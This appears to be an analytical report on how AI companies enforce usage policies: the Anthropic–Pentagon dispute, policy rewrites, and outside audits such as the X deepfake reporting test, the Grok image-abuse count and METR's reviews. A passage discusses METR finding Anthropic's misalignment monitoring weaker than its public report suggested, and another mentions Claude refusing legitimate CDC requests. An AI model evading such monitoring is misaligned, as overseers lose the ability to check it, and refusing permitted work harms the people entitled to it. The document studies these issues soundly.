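| ChatGPT, parental controls | Terms required parental permission | Disputed | 26 August 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 34 days | Prompted, though probably begun earlier |
| OpenAI, campaign messages | March 2023 | By August 2023 | August 2023 | No specific fix announced | None | No dated response |
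| OpenAI, candidate's chatbot | March 2023 | By January 2024 | January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | Days | Prompted |
| Meta, nudify ads | Before June 2025 | By June 2025, probably by January | January and June 2025 | June 2025, after some earlier removals | Days after CBS asked; about five months after the first report | Prompted; origin of earlier removals unclear |
| Apple and Google, first list | Before January 2026 | By late January 2026 | Late January 2026 | Late January 2026 | About a week or less for Apple | Prompted |
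| Apple and Google, second list | Before January 2026 | By mid-April 2026 | By 15 April 2026 | Mid-April 2026 | Probably days | Prompted |

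## How commercial and government interests change what is enforced

Journalists, plaintiffs and regulators mostly want AI companies to enforce their rules more strictly. Customers may want looser enforcement, and a government that is also a customer can punish a company for keeping a rule the government dislikes. Companies also have a financial reason to enforce the rules that protect their own business.

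### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version built for national security work. Anthropic let the department use it in ways the public may not, such as for offensive cyber operations. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic banned its use throughout for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. The department did not treat these bans as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

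That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" wording. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions, which would treat Claude as essential even though the supply chain label would treat it as a danger to national security.

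Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving heavy users such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

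Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly on technical grounds. Amodei told the department that Claude wasn't reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that a promise to stay within the law was not enough on surveillance, because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

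The department answered that elected officials and the people they appoint should decide which lawful operations to run, and that no supplier should have a veto. It also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If that is true, the bans would have restricted it little in practice, and the two sides were mostly arguing about who had final authority over Claude's use.

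Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, gave two reasons to worry about that. He said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the department call them in real time if it needed an exception, which would be difficult for a commander in the middle of an operation. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Before the department imposed the sanctions, Amodei told it that Anthropic did not object to the contractor's use of Claude.

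I think the democratic argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from somebody else, which nobody disputed it could do.

 It is a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude in its civilian work.

A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains that Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Department of War had relied on two different laws. The courts have reached opposite results.

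| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk covered | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation by "any person" |
| First ruling | For Anthropic, 26 March 2026 | Against Anthropic, 8 April 2026 |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | Against Anthropic, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

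In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a proper hearing. By then, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivering it. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. That email is hard to reconcile with suspecting Anthropic of sabotage.

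The Washington judges were applying a broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises their opinions. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motives didn't matter. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, so it could train Claude to refuse something the department considered lawful and necessary. The majority also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the law as covering deliberate, deceptive subversion, and warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

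*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

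Nobody accused the Pentagon of breaking either ban, but Anthropic would have struggled to detect a violation. The company cannot see the department's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model after delivery. Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic has no access to them. The government punished Anthropic for refusing to delete two bans that Anthropic could not police. The bans still had some force, because a customer that intends to honour its contract will follow them.

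Keeping the bans was expensive for Anthropic, though perhaps less so than it looks. The company presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But in their April order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the Washington judges pointed to evidence that Anthropic had also gained financially. Amodei had told his staff that the public saw them as heroes and that Claude had reached second place in the App Store. When a company profits from holding to a principle, outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive contributed.

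### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In 2025, critics wanted Microsoft to enforce its rules against a military customer, Israel's defence ministry. In May, after protests by its employees, Microsoft announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms of service. It conceded that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

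On 6 August the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli intelligence agency Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft ordered a second review. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account. Microsoft cut off certain cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry, but kept other business with the ministry.

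Microsoft's terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so the rule didn't change between May and September. The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft lacked. Smith explained that, to respect its customer's privacy, the company had checked its own business records and not read the stored content. That is a fair reason for missing the problem, but it also means the May review could not have cleared the ministry. Press reporting clearly prompted the later sanction. Microsoft could at least impose it because the services ran in its own data centres, whereas Anthropic had handed its model over.

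### Rewriting the rule

A company that doesn't want to enforce a rule against a valuable customer can rewrite it instead.

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until 10 January 2024. Two days later, The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that OpenAI had removed the phrase. The new policy still prohibited using the service to harm people, and gave weapons development as an example. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* reported that OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, would not comment on whether this prohibition ruled out military use in general.

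OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open source software, and it told Army Technology that it changed the policy because the old one left unclear whether such work was allowed. That reason would justify an exception for defensive security work, but OpenAI removed the whole ban. In its changelog entry for that day, OpenAI said only that the policies had become clearer and more specific to each service, so a customer who relied on it would not have known that the ban was gone.

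Google's weapons pledge was a voluntary safety commitment about its own conduct, not strictly a usage policy. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) traces it to the 2018 outcry over Project Maven, Google's contract with the Defense Department. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build weapons or certain surveillance systems. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*, the pledge covered technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally acceptable norms".

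On 4 February 2025, Google removed its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reported that a spokesperson, asked about the change, pointed to a blog post arguing that "democracies should lead in AI development". Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Google's chief executive had attended Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. The timing suggests government influence but doesn't show that anyone in government asked for the change. Google may instead have wanted defence contracts that its competitors were free to take. Either way, Google had made the pledge in 2018 because of outside pressure, and no law required the company to keep it once that pressure faded.

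Some policy rewrites are reasonable. Anthropic used to ban all lobbying and campaign content. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting, explaining that users had found the old rule got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic had a commercial interest in pleasing those users, but it announced what it was relaxing, and why, a month before the change took effect. That gave critics time to object, which they did not have when OpenAI changed its military ban.

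### Exceptions for approved customers

OpenAI's policy of 20 November 2026 keeps strict rules for the public while letting selected customers do more. Users in general may not use its services to develop, buy or use weapons. National security, intelligence and law enforcement uses need OpenAI's approval. The late-2025 version already required approval for national security and intelligence uses, and the 2026 policy added law enforcement. OpenAI may also exempt specific partners from other restrictions case by case, after considering who they are, what they want to do and what safeguards they will use.

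There are good reasons for such exceptions. A public health agency may well need answers that a company would hesitate to give a stranger. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix this.

OpenAI bases its approvals on principles it introduced in July 2026 in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships*. Under these principles, it will not support mass domestic surveillance, the use of force without appropriate human judgement, or attempts to evade the law. The principles don't rule out offensive military operations or help with targeting, and they don't require a human to approve each action a weapon takes.

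OpenAI defines the forbidden surveillance partly as "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection and monitoring. That wording is loose enough that it might allow a very large programme if a legislature had authorised it with some limits. Anthropic's complaint was that existing law permits too much surveillance.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon around the time the department broke with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* claims instead that the deal had more guardrails than Anthropic's, and criticises other companies for relying mainly on usage policies. That criticism applied to Anthropic, which couldn't observe whether the Pentagon obeyed its two bans.

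But OpenAI's contract also allows "all lawful purposes", according to the text quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*. The contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department writes its own policy, so it could in principle loosen that limit. However, the contract cites the January 2023 version of the department's weapons directive, which may make this harder.

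Exceptions also make enforcement much harder to judge from outside. If a journalist discovers that a police force is using ChatGPT in a way the public policy forbids, OpenAI may have missed a violation, or it may have approved the use months ago. OpenAI expects its decisions to accumulate into something like "case law", but it promises to share those precedents only within the company. Without a public list of exceptions, outsiders can't know which rules apply to which customer, even if they have the full usage policy.

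### Rules that protect the business

Both Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit customers from using their models to train competitors. OpenAI's rule covers training data, test questions, scores, rankings and corrections, even if the customer passes them to somebody else and never trains a model. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes this as a clarification of existing restrictions. Anthropic also bans access from unsupported regions and bans services that disguise which software is sending requests to Claude.

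Companies have an incentive to enforce rules against copying their models faster than rules that protect other people, such as bans on fraud, because they lose money themselves when a customer copies a model.

Some cases fit this prediction, including two in which Anthropic acted without a demand from a regulator or newspaper. In August 2025 it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was normal in the industry. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked unofficial programming tools that logged in through customers' Claude subscriptions. These tools were costing Anthropic money, because a subscription costs far less than paying for heavy use through the API.

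However, Anthropic did not act very quickly in either case. The unofficial tools had worked for months before Anthropic blocked them. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. The companies would not have got that far if Anthropic had enforced the rule quickly. By comparison, Anthropic's software can block a dangerous answer about biological weapons before the user sees it, and the company banned the accounts behind the 2025 espionage campaign over about ten days.

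No company publishes the time from first violation to sanction for each rule, and Anthropic doesn't break down its almost eightfold rise in bans by rule, so averages for different rules can't be compared reliably.

A company could act much faster against customers in prohibited countries and mass copying than against stalkers because the first two are easier to detect. A payment card or internet address can reveal a customer's country, and mass copying produces unusual traffic, but a stalker's questions about someone's daily routine may look ordinary. Even a company that cared only about victims would probably catch a customer in a prohibited country before it caught a stalker.

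A fairer comparison would use cases where the software had already detected the violation. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI left his account open after its software had repeatedly flagged his messages. Anthropic's block on unofficial tools took effect automatically once its systems detected them. This difference supports the critics only slightly, because closing a suicidal teenager's account carries a risk that cutting off a programming tool does not.

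The companies also give safety reasons for these rules. OpenAI argues that training on its outputs can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. This risk is real, because a copied model might help with an attack that the original would refuse. But OpenAI's ban applies to models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own, so it covers a competitor with excellent safeguards and might not cover a dangerous model that doesn't compete with OpenAI. Anthropic's rule fits the safety argument better, because it requires permission to train any AI model on Claude's outputs, competing or not.

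In September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional limits to companies majority-owned from unsupported countries such as China, arguing that those countries' governments could force the companies to share data or help intelligence agencies. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The rule may also hold back competitors, but Anthropic probably had some reason beyond that year's profits to give up that much revenue.

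Anthropic and OpenAI have good grounds for requiring resellers to get permission, because a reseller that hides its customers makes it impossible to ban the right person. But when Anthropic limits people's use of their own Claude subscriptions in unofficial programming tools, the rule mainly protects its prices, since it can still identify those customers, read their requests and close their accounts.

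## What outside tests and scorecards found

AI companies choose which enforcement figures to publish, so outsiders who want other figures have to produce their own. They have five main ways to do this.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a violation and report it | Whether the company acts on a complaint, and how fast | How the company treats violations that nobody reports |
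| Send a model prohibited requests | How often the model refuses | What the company does to people who keep asking |
| Count violations posted in public | How often safeguards fail with real users | Private use, and anything already deleted |
| Score companies' disclosures | What a company says it does | Whether it does it |
| Review a company's private records | Whether the records support the company's claims | Anything the company withholds |

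Testers who plant violations or send requests also choose their own cases, which avoids the bias of relying on cases that reached the news.

### Fake nudes on X

*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether X enforced its own rule on non-consensual nudity as readily as it acted on copyright complaints. The rule bans intimate images shared without consent, including sexualised deepfakes, and says X will immediately and permanently suspend whoever first posts them. At the time, no federal law required X to remove such images, but the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) required platforms to remove copyrighted material promptly after a valid notice.

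The researchers generated five nude images of women who don't exist, and used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that the images didn't resemble any real person. They opened ten X accounts and posted all five images from each, making 50 posts. After at least ten days, they reported the 25 posts from five of the accounts as non-consensual nudity. A week later they reported the other 25 as copyright infringement. Each report came from an account in the name of the woman in the image and asked X to remove the image immediately.

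X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours. The fastest removal took about 13 hours, and the average was 20.3 hours. It removed none of the images in the other group in three weeks. X also temporarily suspended all five accounts in the copyright group, but took no action against the five accounts in the other group, although its own rule called for permanent suspension.

Since both groups contained the same pictures, X was evidently able to remove them within a day. But the groups differed in the evidence given to reviewers, not only in the law. A copyright report has to include a street address, a legal statement and a link to the original image, and X had asked for more information when the researchers tried a shorter version in a pretest. The copyright reviewers could therefore compare the post with the original. A reviewer of the nudity reports had to take a stranger's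 word that she was the woman in the photo and hadn't agreed to its publication, on a platform that allows consensual pornography. That harder judgement could explain some delays or rejections, but it doesn't explain why X sent no replies for three weeks.

The study was small and covered one platform. All five images showed young white women. The posts averaged eight views each, so X may have put them behind viral images in its review queue. X also removed all the copyright-reported copies of a given image within minutes of each other, which suggests that it made about five decisions rather than 25, though the result is so lopsided that the smaller number hardly matters.

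X didn't remove any of the 50 posts before the researchers reported them, but this is not good evidence of weak detection. X permits adult nudity, the researchers had tagged the posts as pornography, and nothing in them showed a lack of consent.

Worryingly, X accepted all 25 copyright claims, even though each came from an invented woman with a randomly generated address. The legal duty that made X act quickly may also have made it easy to fool, and someone could use the same form to take down a photo they merely dislike. The process also serves real victims badly, because they usually hold the copyright only if they took the picture themselves, and X passes the complainant's name and address to the person who posted it.

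American law has changed since the audit. Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to offer a clear way to report such images, remove them within 48 hours of a verified report, and remove identical copies, according to the news site Indicator. The last requirement would fix a problem Li and colleagues noticed in their pretests, when reporting one copy of an image left a duplicate online.

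Indicator checked the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline. Having a form is not enough, since X already had one in 2024. Finding out whether X now acts on these reports would require repeating the 2024 audit, and a good result would be evidence of compelled enforcement because the law now requires the removals. The 2024 result is better evidence of what X did when it had only its own rule to follow.

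### Refusals and account sanctions

Tests of AI products mostly measure refusals. A tester types a request that the usage policy forbids and records whether the model complies. This tests the model's training and filters, but not whether the company acts against the person who asked.

Refusals alone give weak protection against someone persistent. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests for help with a phishing email. A fraudster who tries ten different wordings has about a 65% chance of getting help at least once, if the attempts are independent. If the company closes the account after three attempts, the chance falls to 27%. A real fraudster would probably do better than this by learning from each refusal, and could also open a new account.

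A model can refuse a request without the company banning the user who sent it. ChatGPT refused to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user kept the account and later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. The nine Reuters reporters who tested Grok in early 2026 found cases where it failed to refuse, but their results don't show whether xAI would have banned an ordinary user who sent the same requests.

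Nobody seems to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 in which many accounts deliberately broke a major chatbot's rule to see whether the company would sanction them. Such a test would be slow and expensive, and researchers would lose an account each time the company's enforcement worked.

### Counting what Grok did in public

Grok answers people on X in public, so researchers can count its failures without sending it any requests. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) used ten accounts to visit Grok's replies page at random times between 19 February and 27 March 2026. They collected about two million conversations, and Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them.

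The researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041 conversations. They used an AI model, Qwen3.5, to check whether the user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and whether Grok had complied. The model flagged 2,643 conversations. After adding human annotation, the researchers lowered the estimate to about 1,500, or 3% of the conversations they could analyse.

X announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothes for any user. Grok was still doing so five weeks later and continued throughout the study period. In 60% of the abusive conversations, the user asked for something more revealing, and in 42% the user asked for clothing to be removed or for more nudity (one conversation could count under both). Most of the targets were women or looked feminine, and nearly a quarter were private individuals.

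The 3% is a share of conversations in which Grok produced an image, so it leaves out requests that Grok refused. It would point to enormous demand if Grok was refusing 99 out of 100 such requests, or to a weak filter if Grok was refusing hardly any. We also can't compare the figure with the 6,700 images an hour that another researcher counted in January, because we don't know what fraction of Grok's conversations the sample included.

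The estimate is also uncertain because X or the users had apparently deleted the pictures from the other 1,436 conversations. If all of those pictures were abusive, the true share would be 5.7%, nearly double the estimate. That is an extreme assumption, but X is presumably most likely to remove abusive images, so a study like this will tend to miss some of the violations that X dealt with.

The 3% figure also doesn't cover what happened to the people who made the requests. They asked in public, so researchers could check how many of their accounts X had suspended. This would test sanctions using real violations instead of fake requests. ChatGPT and Claude conversations are private, so nobody could run the same test on them without the companies' help.

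### Scoring the White House commitments

Scorecards cost less than experiments and can cover many more companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the voluntary safety commitments the White House launched in July 2023. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders attack its models to look for weaknesses, or pays people who report flaws. A company earned a point for each indicator it met, according to its own public documents up to the end of 2024.

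OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13%. The average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 earned nothing. (The paper also gives 22.9% for this commitment, but that can't be right. With 11 zeros and no company above 66.7%, the average could not exceed 20.8%.)

These scores measure openness as much as conduct. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it gets zero. It may have good reason for silence, since a detailed description of its defences could help a thief. Companies may also lack the authority to reveal what they have shared with governments or with each other. And only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company that discloses nothing about the other seven may still be keeping them. Wang and colleagues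 accept these limits, but they point out that at least one company met each security indicator, though none met them all. They take this as a sign that other companies could disclose more without weakening their security.

A company can also earn points without doing much. The average score for watermarking and other ways of tracing AI-made content was 92%, largely because companies that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers also ignored leaks and press reports so that each company controlled its own score. That makes the comparison fairer, but it also means Meta would not have lost a point over a scandal like the one about its internal chatbot rules.

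The scorecard measures little about usage policies in particular. Every company except Apple got the point for reporting inappropriate uses, which requires only a published list. The indicator closest to enforcement was whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with misuse. Only Google and Inflection earned that point, by identifying such a team and showing that it had adequate resources or the authority to act. Yet Google reported no enforcement under its generative AI policy in 2024, while OpenAI, which published threat reports that year about accounts it had banned, did not get the point.

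Some scores also depend on who did the scoring. Two researchers scored every company separately and at first agreed on 76% of the 480 judgements. They call this substantial agreement, but two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. They settled the rest by discussion and blamed many of the disagreements on the wording of the commitments. For example, it is hard to say what a company must do to satisfy a promise to work on "protecting children".

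Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the promises had changed what a company does. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest, but they may have been doing and publishing the same things before they made the promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report after six months on what they did to meet each commitment, partly to show whether they would have done it anyway.

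### What private evidence adds

Checking whether a company's disclosures are accurate requires seeing its private evidence. METR, a group that evaluates AI models and their risks, has done this several times with Anthropic.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, The Next Web reported. Misalignment means that a model acts against its developer's intentions. The rating covers misbehaviour by models, not violations by users, but detecting either depends on monitoring that outsiders can't normally inspect.

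For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk from misalignment, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

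A scorecard could not have found this, because it would have relied on the same public documents, which made Anthropic's monitoring look better than it was by leaving the examples out. Anthropic may have had a legitimate reason to omit them, since describing what its monitoring misses could help someone evade it.

METR's access was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped METR from publishing it. It did neither, and METR changed no conclusions after Anthropic's comments. Still, if a company can veto reviews, the published ones may be more favorable than those it blocks, and readers can't tell whether any were blocked.

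METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out two weeks later and dealt with AI systems that speed up AI research. Anthropic gave METR the internal report and extensive private data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers when it had done so and whether the conclusions depended on the missing material. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic had also shared private material for METR's review of the February edition, and METR still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

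Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just a verdict. Other scientists could then judge both the risk and the evaluator's work for themselves, which would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Cotra, who worked on one of METR's investigations, also doubts that outsiders can "verify" much at present, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to prove or disprove.

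That second objection is much weaker for usage policies, because the company's logs record whether a reviewer read a flagged conversation, how long that took and whether the company closed the account. An outsider with access could draw 500 flagged conversations at random and publish these facts without publishing anything users wrote.

### Permission to test

Outsiders who test a company's enforcement without its cooperation may break the same rules they are testing. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", so it decides who may look for its failures. It may rarely use the ban against academics, but they can't know that in advance, and a doctoral student who needs six months of access risks losing it.

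Companies seem to do little to reassure outsiders who might report flaws. In the White House study, companies scored an average of 34% for encouraging such reports, and half scored zero. Wang and colleagues connect this with Longpre and others (2024), who found that companies' protections for outside researchers were unclear and uneven, and argued that fear of legal action discourages people from reporting what they find.

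Longpre and others want a legal safe harbour that would protect researchers who test systems responsibly from being sued for it. The safe harbour would also have to protect researchers' accounts to be useful for testing enforcement. Li and colleagues cite an American case in which academics who wanted to test job sites with fake profiles won in federal court. Such a win may remove the fear of prosecution, but it doesn't oblige a company to keep a tester's account open. Even Fontana and colleagues, who only read public posts, spread their work over ten accounts because X would have been more likely to limit or block a single account.

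Companies have some good reasons to be cautious about outside testing. A researcher's request for a phishing email looks the same as a fraudster's, and if researchers were exempt, fraudsters would claim to be researchers. Anyone who publishes a way around a filter also gives it to people who want to misuse it. Tests also take up reviewers' time. Li and colleagues calculated that their 25 copyright notices added about 0.017% to the number X receives in a year, but an automated test could send a million requests.

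These reasons justify putting conditions on testing, but not banning every test the company hasn't invited. The X audit is a decent model, since its images showed no real people, reached almost no one, and were kept off platforms where volunteers would have had to review them. A safe harbour could require similar precautions, cap the number of requests, and make researchers give the company time to fix a bypass before publishing it. It would still have to exclude some tests, such as trying to generate sexual images of children.

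Registration is harder to design. If researchers had to tell the company which accounts were theirs, its staff could treat those accounts differently, which would make the test worthless. Someone else would have to hold the list until the test ended. A university could do it, but university ethics boards may not be enough of a check on the tests. The board that considered the X audit classed it as "not regulated" because it technically involved no human subjects, and the researchers took this as a sign that ethics boards can't be the only safeguard.

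## How self-regulation has worked in other industries

Other industries regulated themselves long before AI companies did, and researchers have measured some of the results. The best evidence concerns pollution. US law requires factories to report their toxic emissions, and inspectors who doubt a plant's figures can take another sample.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry launched its Responsible Care programme in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so accidents at careless firms hurt careful ones too. Nash observes in a chapter for the US National Academies that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their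 members only in industries that people distrust or consider unsafe.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association made the programme a condition of membership. The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for cutting pollution. Each firm assessed its own progress annually, and no outsider had to check the assessment. The association could expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements. A board member described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law also limits how far rival firms may punish one another.

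*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether an industry could regulate itself without penalties. This might work because chief executives could embarrass a laggard at a closed meeting, and firms could teach each other cheaper ways to cut waste. But a badly run firm could also join a self-regulation program for the good reputation and change nothing.

They used emissions reports from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, covering 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the emissions expected from a facility of its size, in its part of the industry, in that year. By this measure, a firm improved if it became cleaner relative to similar firms.

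In the main comparison, members improved slightly more slowly than non-members, by about a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' yearly improvement. In King and Lenox's stricter test, which relied on firms that joined or left during the period, the gap was not statistically significant. The results are good evidence that the programme didn't speed up its members' progress, but only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

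After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement in toxicity-weighted emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among companies outside Responsible Care and by only about two among members. A member could still have credited the program with large cuts, because emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. Lenox thought the main causes were public pressure and more efficient production, according to Duke Chronicle's *fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Anthropic's ban totals have the same weakness as a chemical firm's list of emission cuts, because there is no similar company without a usage policy to compare them with.

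King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study also measured only emissions, while the codes also covered accidents, transport and workers' health, and members may have done better in those areas.

### Adopting a rule as a symbol

Firms that joined Responsible Care were on average larger and better known than those that didn't, and they polluted more for their size and sector. King and Lenox suggest that some of them joined to avoid scrutiny and blame. Membership made it harder for outsiders to tell good firms from bad ones, and after an accident a member could argue that it had followed accepted practice.

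A firm in this position can adopt a code as a symbol, gaining legitimacy without changing how it runs its plants. The idea comes from work by the sociologists Meyer and Rowan in 1977. Managers may sincerely believe that signing the code and appointing a coordinator amounts to carrying it out. Any deception works only as long as outsiders can't measure what the firm does.

OpenAI's ban on mass-produced campaign messages was close to symbolic in its first five months, when ChatGPT still wrote them on request. But OpenAI may have meant to enforce the ban and not yet been able to, which outsiders can't distinguish from a symbolic ban.

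King and Lenox also explain why a trade association might settle for symbolic action. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch are protecting fish they need themselves, whereas the chemical firms were protecting their reputation, and pollution hurt them only if it damaged that reputation. Their association could therefore serve its members by changing public opinion without reducing pollution. AI companies are in a similar position with much of the misuse they prohibit. If a pensioner loses her savings to a chatbot-written scam, the company loses very little unless the story gets out.

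### What outside checks added

In *Policing Pollution*, a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, Cunningham (1994) identified collective-action problems in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. Every firm benefits from the industry's good reputation whether or not it helps to earn it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. By 1998, some industry leaders were publicly calling the results disappointing.

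The programme then became stricter. By 2002, the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, as the Duke Chronicle reported. Basta later praised the industry's mandatory compliance and auditing in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, and contrasted them with other industries' measures, which seemed to be voluntary.

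King believes his research contributed to the improvement. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report that credited the study with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. King has an obvious interest in that account, but it is plausible. If it is right, the industry accepted outside checks at least partly because outsiders with public data pushed it to.

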